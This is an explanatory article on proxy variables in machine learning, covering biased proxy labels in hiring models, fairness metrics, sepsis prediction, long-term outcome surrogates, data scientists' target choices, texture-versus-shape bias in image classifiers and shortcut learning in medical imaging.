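# Proxy variables in machine learning: training on what is easy to measure, and the consequences for fairness

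## What a proxy is in a machine learning system

In machine learning, a proxy is a variable used in place of another that it correlates with. Developers often choose a proxy because it is easier to measure than what they care about, but a model can also come to rely on one that nobody chose. A health system wants to know how ill its patients are and has records of what their care cost. A police force wants to know who commits crime and has records of arrests. A program that looks for dogs in photographs has only pixel values. In each case, developers build a system on the quantity they have and treat its output as information about the one they care about. This often works well, but when it works badly, it can be worse for some groups of people than for others, which is why proxies matter so much in research on fairness.

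The word "proxy" covers several different relationships that are easy to confuse, and one example contains all of them. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes a company that receives thousands of applications for every job and wants a model to help sift them. The company wants to know each applicant's "employee quality", but nobody can measure that directly because it has many sides and is partly a matter of social convention. The company does have performance reviews, so it trains a model to predict review scores from CVs and ranks applicants by their predicted scores.

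### From a CV to a decision

The firm uses supervised learning, which means learning from examples that already come with an answer. The examples are people the firm hired in past years. For each person, it has features, which are whatever it can read from the CV (degree, previous employers, years in each post), and a label, which is the review. For simplicity, the label is 1 for a good review and 0 for a poor one. During training, an algorithm searches for patterns that connect features to labels. The firm then applies those patterns to new applicants, for whom it has a CV but no review.

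In *Algorithmic Bias*, the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson illustrates one of the simplest ways of doing this with skis and snowboards. The program plots every known object by length and width, adds the unknown object, and gives it the most common label among its five nearest neighbours. If four of them are snowboards, the program classifies the new object as a snowboard. The firm could treat CVs the same way by turning each one into a list of numbers, finding the five past employees whose numbers are closest to the applicant's, and counting how many had good reviews. If four did, the applicant's score is 0.8. Commercial systems mostly use more elaborate methods, but they too can produce such a score, which estimates how likely the label is to be 1. Nobody has written down a rule about what makes a good employee. Johnson argues that a program can operate as if it contained a stereotype even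 though its code only calculates distances, because the stereotype is in the pattern of the examples.

To turn scores into decisions, the firm also has to pick a decision threshold, say 0.6, and interview everyone who scores above it. *Classification*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, bases the threshold on how bad each kind of mistake is. The best threshold is 0.5 if interviewing a weak candidate is exactly as bad as missing a strong one, and higher if it is worse.

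Four symbols keep the pieces apart.

| Symbol | Name | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Y* | Target attribute | Employee quality, which no record contains |
| Y | Proxy label | Whether a past employee got a good review |
| X | Features | The contents of the CV |
| S | Protected attribute | Sex or race, on which law or morality restricts different treatment |

In this notation, the algorithm estimates P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of a good review given the CV. The firm wants P(Y* = 1 | X), the probability of a good employee given the CV. More data and a better algorithm will improve the estimate of the first probability, but they won't change the difference between the two.

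### Three roles for a proxy

Some proxies are inputs that stand in for a property of the world. A degree on a CV stands in for what the applicant knows, and five years in a job stands in for skill at it. In Johnson's description of object recognition, pixel values stand in for a shape, and the shape stands in for being a dog. Such inputs can be poor indicators of the property, but training offers some protection, because a reasonable algorithm will learn to give little weight to a line on the CV that has no connection with the label.

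A proxy label, which stands in for the target attribute, has no such protection, because the algorithm's errors are measured against that label. According to the same textbook's *Introduction*, biases in the definition of the outcome are certain to bias the predictions relative to what the developer cares about, while biases in other variables need not. The firm can choose how to define the outcome. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) asks whether a good employee is the one who sells the most products or the one who is never late. Suppose the firm picks punctuality. If people with an immigrant background are on average poorer and live further from work, they will be late more often because of traffic and trains, and the label will count against them even where they outperform their colleagues at everything else. This could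 happen even if the attendance records were accurate, because the firm is treating punctuality as a measure of how good an employee is.

A neutral feature can also stand in for a protected attribute. Suppose the firm deletes sex from its data, but some CVs list a women's college. In *Why The Proxy Problem Is So Hard*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2025) gives the example of Wellesley College. Having studied there may help to predict an outcome at least partly because it correlates with sex. If the law barred that feature, the algorithm would find others that correlate with sex, perhaps slightly less well, and the same would happen if the law barred those. Hellman stresses that this requires no motive. The firm deliberately chose its reviews as the best available substitute for something it wanted to know, but it never wanted to know anyone's sex and may have tried to avoid knowing it.

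One line of a CV can play two of these roles at once. The women's college is evidence of both the applicant's education and the applicant's sex. So it makes little sense to call a variable a proxy without saying what it is a proxy for.

### How good a label is a performance review?

Performance reviews are a reasonable choice because they already exist, cover everyone on the payroll, and are officially meant to track how well people do their jobs. But they are noisy. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) pooled 132 independent samples and put the agreement between supervisors' ratings at 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement. The figure was 0.57 for managerial jobs and 0.68 for other jobs. A model that predicts an applicant's review is therefore predicting a rating on which two supervisors would often have differed.

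Noise that affects everyone equally makes the model less accurate without favouring any group. Bias is the bigger worry for fairness, and Fawkes and colleagues point to extensive evidence that reviews are both less informative about some demographic groups and biased against them. The direction of the bias can depend on which rating is used. Benson, Li and Shue (2025) studied 30,000 management-track employees at a large North American retail chain. Women there received higher performance ratings than men on average, but 8.3% lower ratings for "potential", and were 14% less likely to be promoted, as Somers reports for the MIT Sloan School of Management. Models trained on these two ratings could easily be biased in opposite directions, even though the ratings describe the same employees.

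Even the number of points on a rating scale can change the gap between groups. A substantial gender gap in student ratings of instructors disappeared when a professional school at a North American university moved from a ten-point scale to a six-point one, according to the Rotman School of Management's *Can we fix unconscious bias in hiring?* On an online platform for home services, workers from racial minorities averaged 4.72 under five-star ratings and other workers averaged 4.79, according to the Institute for Gender and the Economy's *Changing the five star rating scale can eliminate effects of racism*. *A Simple Way to Reduce Racial Discrimination in Online Ratings* reports no observed racial gap in ratings or income after the platform switched, unannounced, to thumbs up or thumbs down. The new scale changed the ratings, Y, but presumably not the workers' relative quality, Y*. These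 raters were students and customers, not managers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a firm's annual reviews.

### Checking a model against its own label

Suppose the firm tests its model for fairness before using it. The usual tests compare groups on one of a few measures.

The false negative rate is the share of people with a positive label whom the model rejects. If 50 men in the test data had good reviews and the model rejects 10 of them, the rate for men is 20%. The false positive rate is the share of people with a negative label whom the model accepts. If another 50 men had poor reviews and the model accepts 10 of them, that rate is also 20%. Calibration means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to. If 100 men and 100 women all score 0.6, and 60 in each group turn out to have good reviews, the score is calibrated at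 that level.

All of these definitions refer to Y. Suppose the test data cover 100 men and 100 women, and 50 of each are actually good employees. Managers give good reviews to all 50 of the good men but to only 40 of the good women.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Good employees (Y* = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| Good reviews (Y = 1) | 50 | 40 |
| Shortlisted, among those with good reviews | 40 of 50 | 32 of 40 |
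| Shortlisted, among those with poor reviews | 10 of 50 | 12 of 60 |
| False negative rate, measured on reviews | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate, measured on reviews | 20% | 20% |
| False negative rate, measured on true quality | 20% | 32% |

The model is fair by the firm's test because both error rates are the same for men and women. The last row, for Y*, shows errors that this test misses. If the model treats the 10 marked-down women like everyone else with a poor review, it shortlists 2 of them. In total it then shortlists 34 of the 50 good women and rejects 16, a false negative rate of 32%. The firm could not discover this from its data because it has no record of Y*.

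The assumption about those 10 women matters. Fawkes and colleagues prove that the false negative rate measured on the reviews is correct if managers' only mistakes are to mark good people down, and if those mistakes are unrelated to the model's predictions given a person's group and true quality. The second condition would hold if managers erred at random, but it fails if they mark women down for, say, a career break that also appears on the CV, because the model will then learn to do the same. Even when both conditions hold, the false positive rate measured on the reviews is wrong. With the counts in the table, the model would shortlist 8 of the 10 marked-down women, and only 4 of the 50 women who are not good employees. Women's true false positive rate would be 8%, against 20% for men, so the model would shortlist weak men more readily than weak women.

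Biased ratings can make calibration misleading too. In the earlier example, managers rated 60 of the 100 men and 60 of the 100 women who scored 0.6 as good employees. If they had marked down 15 good women in that group and no men, 75 of the women would actually be good employees, compared with 60 of the men, even though they all had the same score.

Fawkes and colleagues examined standard benchmark datasets used in fairness research and judged that 69% of those tied to a real decision had a biased proxy label. They also calculated how far off a fairness measure could be for a given amount of error in the data. For one model trained on a well-known census dataset to have equal error rates, they allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of the population to be missing. The worst-case gap between groups then reached the largest value the measure can take. This is an upper bound, so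 the test can't rule out even the largest gap, but the model's actual gap may be smaller. Missing data also affects the hiring firm, which has no reviews for the applicants it rejected.

Comparing shortlisting rates is more reliable because it doesn't use the label. In the table, the model shortlists 50 men and 44 women, and the firm can see that gap however bad its reviews are. But the firm would still need Y* to tell whether the gap reflects a difference in quality. The *Classification* chapter argues that equal error rates on an inadequate target do no good, and that if people cannot agree on an adequate target, the right course may be to suspend the use of supervised learning.

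### Proxies in ordinary reasoning

The firm need not stop using proxies. It used them even before it had a model, when a recruiter inferred competence from a degree. Johnson argues that reliance on proxies "will be a necessary feature of most inductive reasoning", because we usually can't observe what we want to know. Her example is object recognition, where a program works from pictures rather than the objects themselves. She makes a related point about bias, by which she means any assumption that fills a gap in the evidence. Her example here is a robot that has to find its way through an obstacle course from flat images. The images alone don't determine the shape of what lies ahead, so the robot needs a working assumption, such as that light comes from above. No one would call this assumption unjust, and although it fails in some places, it is right nearly everywhere the robot is likely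 to go.

Even a sensible proxy may do harm that is hard to avoid. Johnson describes a philosophy department that removes names from job applications to be fair to women and relies on publication record. By the figures she cites, women write about 14 to 16% of published papers in philosophy but make up nearer 25% of the faculty. Keeping the criterion therefore disadvantages women, but dropping it would arguably make the committee less able to pick out strong candidates, at least as the profession now defines them. Johnson doubts that any replacement would escape the same objection.

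## Why developers train on proxies

A firm building a hiring model might train it on performance reviews because no record directly measures employee quality. Other developers could in principle measure the outcome they want, but the data would arrive years too late, or experts would have to judge every case by hand. Often a company or hospital also already has a record that seems close enough to the desired outcome. A single project can have several of these reasons for using a proxy.

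### Targets that nobody can observe

*Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes an employer who wants personable sales staff. The employer can't easily define "personable", let alone measure it, but monitors sales, so settles for predicting sales figures.

Developers can easily make this substitution without noticing. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (Black, Naidu et al., 2023) reports a classroom exercise with 37 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. After a lecture on how design choices cause harm, the students defined prediction tasks in teams. The finance team chose "creditworthiness", which a model can't yet predict because it has no agreed measure. In the organ transplant team, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one. Hospital records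 can supply labels only for the second task. If past allocations were unfair, a model could predict them accurately and still be a bad guide to who should get an organ.

### Outcomes that arrive too late

An online platform may want to know whether a change to its ranking algorithm will keep people coming back six months from now. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), who gathered 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities for a workshop, report in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that platforms with over 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year. With that many experiments, a platform can't wait six months for each result. Platforms typically run short experiments, measure things like clicks, comments and return visits, and extrapolate to the long term.

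Early results usually predict later ones. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same launch decision as two months. But Sigerson and colleagues also describe exceptions, especially involving content quality. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed that relied less on signals of quality, and the biggest effect came from switching off the signals for clickbait and "ad farms". After one month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A system trained on the first month's activity would have favoured the feed that reduced activity in the long run.

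The choice of early signal can matter a lot. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) considers a business choosing whom to target to raise revenue over 18 months. A policy trained on revenue from the first one to six months did not detectably outperform the status quo. The alternative is a surrogate index, which predicts the long-term outcome from several early measures. After the first month, estimates based on the index were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual 18-month revenue. The workshop participants generally found it hard to find a better proxy than the short-run version of the outcome they cared about, but they too named revenue as a case where the short-run version can mislead.

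### Ready-made records and expensive experts

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. Epic Systems, a health care software vendor, built a model to predict it. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the first version was trained on cases that hospitals had billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Hospitals already produce billing codes, so the label took little extra work to obtain, but hospitals bill differently from one another and clinicians miss cases. Developers who predict the cost of care in place of health need also rely on records that exist for payment.

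Epic reported an area under the curve of 76 to 83%. This is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would get 50%. Researchers at Michigan got 63% when they used a clinical definition of sepsis and took account of whether clinicians had already acted. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined 77,582 hospitalisations. The model scored 62% on predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 47% on predictions made before clinicians had ordered any relevant test or treatment. The drop may be partly because the model has so little data early in a stay, but we would also expect it if the model had largely learned to detect clinicians' suspicions.

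Epic's spokesperson offered a reasonable defence in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, pointing out that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that the current international one, Sepsis-3, didn't exist when Epic developed the first model. Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on Sepsis-3. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions across 227,091 hospital encounters. The new version scored 82 to 92% at four health systems and beat the old one at each. The improvement can't be attributed to the better label alone, because Epic also changed the type of model and let each site tune it to local data.

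Even Sepsis-3 is a substitute for the standard method, physician review of each patient's records, which is impractical for large datasets. The automated version counts only patients for whom clinicians ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out anyone whose sepsis went untreated. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters and checked the automated labels by hand in just 35 records. The sepsis rate was 2.9%, 2.0% or 1.2%, depending on the definition.

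### Making do with the data at hand

Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) found in *Measurement as Bricolage* that data scientists tend to start from the data they already have, rather than following the textbook order of defining a concept, designing a measure and then collecting data. They interviewed fifteen data scientists in late 2023, eight in education and seven in health care, about past projects and a hypothetical one. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's term for building things out of whatever is available.

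The participants balanced five criteria when they chose a target:

- validity, or how well the target captures the concept they care about
- predictability, or how accurately a model can predict the target
- simplicity, or how easily the team can explain and maintain the result
- portability, or how readily the definition transfers to other places
- resource requirements, or what the approach demands in money, staff and time.

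These criteria often conflict. For example, the head of a data science team at an education company considered giving an essay-scoring model several targets, which might have made it more valid, but dropped the idea because it led to "flakier code".

When a target failed on one of the criteria, participants used five strategies to fix it. The first was piggybacking, or borrowing from an earlier project. One participant suggested predicting whether university applicants would get a college grade average above 3.0, because other admissions teams had done so. The essay-scoring team borrowed the usual measure of agreement with human markers, but the model that did best on this measure almost never gave the top score of six, and some students would write as many as 60 attempts trying to get one. The team switched to a measure that left some chance of a perfect score.

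Composing combines several outcomes into one target. A participant who wanted to measure students' "academic work ethic" built a model that predicted their grades from their standardised test scores, then subtracted the predicted grades from the actual ones. A student with a predicted average of 3.4 and an actual average of 2.9 would score −0.5, which the participant would read as a sign of poor work ethic. There was some support for this reading, since the work-ethic scores correlated with who stayed on and graduated, and when the participant taught a first-year class, the students with low work-ethic scores were more willing to copy homework. But a student could also score low because of illness, a job or a school that marks harshly, and the formula would count all of these as a lack of effort.

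In swapping, developers replace one outcome with another. One participant wanted to predict complications of diabetes and began with cardiovascular disease. That was hard to predict, so the participant switched to kidney function, which was closely related to the biomarkers already in the data.

Bridging replaces an outcome that is hard to measure with one that is easier to measure, and checks the second against the first wherever possible. A participant at an online maths tutoring platform wanted to know whether rewritten content helped weak readers, but had reading test scores from only a small fraction of schools. The team trained a neural network to predict those scores from how students worked through an early lesson. The network predicted reasonably well where scores existed, so the team used it for all the other students and found that the new content helped those it had classified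 as poor readers.

Refining means making small corrections to a definition. A participant working on animal health had no mature classification of diseases to draw on, so they wrote a rule for each disease, worked with a vet to find animals the rule misclassified, and revised it. This took 20 to 30 rounds, and the participant was content to stop with about 10% of cases still mislabelled.

### When validity loses to predictability

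The diabetes project became more predictable but less valid. The model's features included kidney measurements so closely related to the definition of the outcome that it was unclear whether the model had found a real predictive signal. The participant accepted this because the project aimed to demonstrate a new method, but would have worried more about a model meant for patients.

Guerdan and colleagues found that participants were generally stricter about predictive performance than about validity. The participant who measured work ethic used a fixed cut-off of 0.7 for the area under the curve to decide whether a project should go ahead. Validity has no comparable number, so developers can more easily relax their standard for it a little each time they change the target. The researchers call this "standard erosion" and saw evidence of it in several projects.

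High accuracy can also hide a problem. One participant built a model to flag patients at risk of coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But only patients who already looked ill to a doctor had been tested, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The participant couldn't find a way around this and abandoned the project.

Passi and Barocas observed a similar process at a large US company, which they call DataVector (a pseudonym), where one of them worked as a data scientist for six months in 2017. A subsidiary sold car dealers leads (the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan) and wanted to improve the leads' quality. The team defined a good lead as one that a given dealer would finance, which meant they had to match people to dealers. But few dealers shared their financing decisions, so the team had too little data to train on.

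The team turned to credit scores. It had these for only about 10% of leads, and only as ranges, such as 476 to 525. Market research suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved the chance of a loan, so the team tried to predict who scored above 500. It had now replaced lead quality with financeability, financeability with a dealer's decision, and that decision with a credit score. Passi and Barocas call this "a *chain* of proxies". The 476 to 525 range included scores on both sides of the threshold, and the models did little better than chance at separating the people in it. Free data on incomes by postcode didn't help. The team couldn't tell whether commercial data would help without buying it first, and decided not to buy it. Two months later the company halted the project.

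Each change also affected who might get a loan. Under the matching version, most people had some chance of reaching a dealer. Under the credit-score version, people with scores below 500 might never reach one, even though some dealers may have financed people like them before. But matching would have reproduced whatever biases the dealers already had, while the credit-score version might have led dealers to consider people they would usually overlook. It isn't obvious which is fairer. The team never explicitly debated the question and chose a version based on what data it could get.

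### What proxies make possible

Many of these projects would have produced nothing if the developers had insisted on the true target. The tutoring platform could have asked schools for more reading tests, but the participant thought this would take time away from lessons and that a rougher measure was good enough for a low-stakes decision.

Proxies also save time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) compared the launch decisions Netflix would make using forecasts from two weeks of data with those it would make using two-month results. The forecasts identified 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported launching, and 79% of the changes they identified were supported by those results. The 95% agreement mentioned earlier is higher partly because most tests lead to no launch either way. The paper estimates that Netflix would need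 about 53% more two-week tests to match the gains from two-month tests. Since each takes roughly a quarter of the time, this seems worthwhile if the company has enough good ideas to test.

Sometimes a shortage of data leads to a measure that nobody would have planned. The participant at the tutoring platform said that with unlimited data the team would have collected test scores, and so would never have built a measure of reading from an early maths lesson. Guerdan and colleagues therefore oppose requiring data scientists to fix their target before training a model. They would rather teams set minimum standards for each criterion in advance and leave the target open. This is a sensible compromise, but the evidence that improvisation helps is fairly weak. It consists mostly of experienced people's accounts of their own projects, with no comparison to what a planned measure would have achieved.

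### What goes unchecked

The participants did check their targets. The essay-scoring team, for example, printed out essays and asked former teachers to explain why each had received its label. But these checks were informal and depended on who was involved. The participant with the coeliac model noticed the flaw partly because of a personal interest in biostatistics. Methods for testing validity exist, but when Black and colleagues surveyed research on fairness, they found that most of it dealt with statistical modelling and that this stage, problem formulation, was understudied.

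A strict accuracy standard can't fill the gap because the test data usually have the same proxy label, as with the hiring firm's reviews. The five criteria also don't include a comparison between groups. The animal health project stopped with about 10% of cases mislabelled, and that figure would be the same if most of the errors fell on one breed.

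## Pixels as proxies for texture, shape and object class

An image classifier relies on proxies even when every label in its training data is correct. In Johnson's dog example, pixel values are a proxy for shape, and shape is a proxy for being a dog. Nobody chooses these proxies the way the hiring firm chose performance reviews. The classifier learns whatever pixel patterns predict the label, and these may not be the ones the developer intended.

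### From light to label

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. A colour image 224 pixels wide and 224 high, a common size for classifiers, has 50,176 pixels with three numbers each, one each for red, green and blue, or 150,528 numbers. They record how much light reached the camera from each direction, which depends on the subject but also on the lighting, the exposure and the camera. A black dog in bright sun can therefore produce higher values than a white dog in deep shade.

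An edge is a place where pixel values change abruptly. The simplest way to find one is to subtract each pixel from its neighbour on the right. If a row of pixels has the values 10, 10, 200 and 200, the differences are 0, 190 and 0, and the 190 marks an edge. A convolutional neural network (CNN) slides many small filters of this kind across the image, and training sets the numbers in the filters. Later layers apply more filters to the results, so they can respond to combinations of edges. Many edges are object boundaries, but shadows and stripes produce edges too.

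Combinations of edges and colours can form a texture or a shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) defines a texture as a region with the same statistics throughout, and a shape as the set of contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form. By these definitions, a single bottle has a shape, while a picture packed with bottles is a texture. Neither texture nor shape is a perfect guide to what an object is. Cats and dogs both have fur, and a dog curled up asleep has an unusual outline.

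The last step turns this evidence into a score for each possible label. The label can then become a proxy for other details about the object, which the picture may contradict. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested five vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images, on pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. The models counted the legs correctly only 2.12% of the time, probably because they recognised the animal and gave the number of legs it usually has.

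### The cue-conflict experiments

Photographs can't show whether a network relies on texture or shape, because a photographed cat has both the outline and the fur of a cat. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. From 160 images of objects and 48 images of textures, they made 1,280 "cue-conflict" pictures, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They had also tested networks on silhouettes and line drawings. The networks did much worse than people on these, but perhaps only because they look so different from photographs.

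Each participant saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons for categories such as car, bottle and bear. Four CNNs classified the same pictures after standard training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs with labels from 1,000 categories. The researchers took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the share that matched the shape.

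People chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. So people usually classified a cat with elephant skin as a cat, while most of the networks usually classified it as an elephant.

One possible reason is that a network can do well on ImageNet without using overall shape. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with BagNets, versions of ResNet-50 that can only use evidence from small patches. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small for the outline of most objects, a BagNet still had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for the full ResNet-50.

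The researchers then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A BagNet with the same small patches, trained and tested on the repainted pictures, got only 10.0%. A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted pictures chose the shape in 81% of its decisions on the cue-conflict pictures, up from 22%. The network's design hadn't changed, so the difference must have come from the training images.

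The network trained only on repainted images had a top-five accuracy of just 82.6% on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but it was more robust than the original network to almost every kind of distortion the researchers tried, except blurring. A network trained on both sets and then fine-tuned on the ordinary one reached 93.3% on ordinary photographs, slightly better than the original.

### Was it really texture?

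These results led many researchers to think of CNNs as inherently biased towards texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this and criticise the experiment on several grounds. The texture in a cue-conflict picture also carries colour and pieces of shape, such as the parts of a chair. It also covers the background, so it takes up more of the picture than the shape does. Participants clicked on icons that showed outlines, which may have nudged them towards shape. More fundamentally, a forced choice between two cues may show which is more conspicuous rather than which one the network relies on in an ordinary photograph.

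*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) provides independent evidence for the point about backgrounds. It reports a version of the test with the texture masked out of the background. Masking raised the scores of ordinary networks by as much as training on stylised images had raised scores on the original test. It should have made little difference if the score measured how well a network represents shape.

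Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each photograph into squares and shuffled them, using a 3 by 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 by 6 grid for the shape of parts. They reduced texture with a smoothing filter that mostly preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the image to grey. Twenty people and a dozen networks classified photographs from the same 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of what each achieved on the original photographs.

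| | 3 by 3 shuffle | 6 by 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

A network that relied mainly on texture should have stayed fairly accurate after shuffling, because the texture inside each square survives. But ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy on the finer grid. Burgert and colleagues conclude that it depended on local shape, meaning the contours of parts. A more modern training recipe greatly reduced this weakness in the same design. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, came closest to people.

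The table may overstate how much more shape matters than texture, because the researchers removed more of the shape than of the texture. By their own measures, smoothing at almost the same setting left 52% of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the squares, as they acknowledge. They chose most of the photographs because a ResNet-50 had classified them with high confidence, so harder pictures might give different results.

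Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, put shape and texture in separate images so that neither could mask the other. They scored a network by how high it ranked the correct label among all possible labels, with 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. If S is the average score on shape images and T the average on texture images, the preference for texture is T / (S + T). For ResNet-50 it was 0.49, or almost no preference, compared with 0.77 on the original cue-conflict pictures. The result depends partly on the categories, since the researchers picked ten with distinctive shapes and ten with distinctive textures.

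They also object to reporting only a ratio. A network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same ratio as one that gets 80% and 20%, though the second is far better at both. A network's "shape bias" could therefore rise just because it has become worse at recognizing textures.

This work casts doubt on the idea that networks have an inherent texture bias, but it supports the idea that training affects which cues a network uses. The subject of the images also matters. When Burgert and colleagues trained the same kind of network on images from different fields, the networks for medical images relied more on colour, and those for aerial and satellite images relied more on texture. This reliance is not necessarily a fault, because colour is useful evidence in dermatology, and farmland has a typical texture but no typical outline. A cue is a shortcut when it predicts the label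 in the training data but isn't the property the model was meant to learn, so the same texture can be a shortcut in one task and the property to be learned in another.

### How newer models behave

Several recent networks can use shape. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) found that several transformers, a newer design than CNNs, still contained information that could separate an object from its background after the researchers randomised the textures. Kim and colleagues found a preference for shape in two families of large models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Language may be part of the reason. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard networks mostly followed texture, while networks trained with guidance from language relied much more on shape.

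Vision-language models rely on shape more than the old CNNs but less than people. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) found that, on the original cue-conflict pictures, these models chose the shape 53 to 74% of the time when answering multiple-choice questions. Changing the wording of the question could lower the figure to 49% or raise it to 72%.

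*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues, 2026) tested current open models on seven conflicts between cues other than texture and shape, including a photograph of one thing with the name of another written across it. People went by the object 67.5% of the time and by the word otherwise. InternVL3.5-8B chose the object 56.7% of the time, and Gemma-4-12B 93.4%. Even within the Qwen3.5 family, the figure ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%, so one model's behaviour is a poor guide to another's.

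When told to go by the word, the four models reported in detail chose it at least 98% of the time. They named a partly covered background object only 54 to 68% of the time when told to. The researchers found that several cues for which instructions worked poorly were hard to recover from what the vision part of the model passes to the language part, and a better prompt can't restore information that the language part never receives.

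Results on pure outlines seem at first to conflict. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 silhouettes from the 16 familiar categories, and 34 were more accurate than people. *BareBones* (Baranwal, Yadav and Rajora, 2026) found that accuracy fell steeply when silhouettes replaced colour pictures of 1,160 Pokémon characters. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 78% to 23% and GPT-4.1 from 79% to 49%, though Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell only from 65% to 53%.

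Picking one of 16 categories is far easier than naming one of over a thousand characters, many with similar bodies, which probably explains much of the difference. The people in the first comparison were also at a disadvantage, because their answers came from Geirhos and colleagues' experiment, which showed each picture for only 0.3 seconds. *BareBones* used small images, which may have hurt the models, and those models are no longer the latest. But *GestaltBench* (2026) found a similar drop when it tested 11 models on more familiar subjects. Their average recognition of animals fell from 78% to 46% when the test re-encoded the images in two ways, one of which kept only sparse black-and-white contours.

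High accuracy also doesn't mean a model works the same way as a person. Athreya and Malladi checked whether models and people failed on the same silhouettes. Of the 34 models that beat human accuracy, only four matched people's errors as closely as people matched each other's.

### Shortcuts in medical images

It rarely matters if photo album software recognizes dogs by their fur. In medicine, a model that relies on the wrong cue can miss a disease, and people may not notice until the model is used at a new hospital.

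Suppose a developer collects 1,000 chest X-rays from each of two hospitals. Hospital A treats the sickest patients, and 80% of its images show pneumonia, compared with 20% at hospital B. The hospitals use different scanners, which leave slightly different traces in the images. A model that recognises only the scanner, and labels everything from A as pneumonia and everything from B as healthy, will be right 80% of the time. It will be just as accurate on new patients from the same hospitals, so the usual test on held-back data won't reveal the problem. At a third hospital with A's scanner, where only 20% of patients have pneumonia, the same model will be right 20% of the time.

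Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, showed how easily such links arise by training simple CNNs to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoided refried beans and which avoided beer, neither of which an X-ray can plausibly show. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research project funded by the US National Institutes of Health.

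Medical Independent (2025) reports an area under the curve of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer, where guessing would give 0.5.

The images probably carry traces of things that go along with diet, such as differences in X-ray equipment. The researchers don't think that knees themselves reveal whether someone eats beans or drinks beer. If people near one clinic drink less beer and that clinic has its own machine, a model can predict beer drinking better than chance by recognizing the machine. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year of an X-ray. The problem was easy to notice in this study because the target was absurd. If the target had been a disease, an area under the curve of 0.73 might have been taken for a modest discovery.

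Some models use signs of treatment as a shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a paper on tools for detecting shortcuts, gives the example of models that use chest drains as a proxy for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Doctors insert a drain to treat the condition, so a model that relies on drains will find patients whose doctors already know about it and may miss those who most need a diagnosis. The first Epic sepsis model may have had the same weakness.

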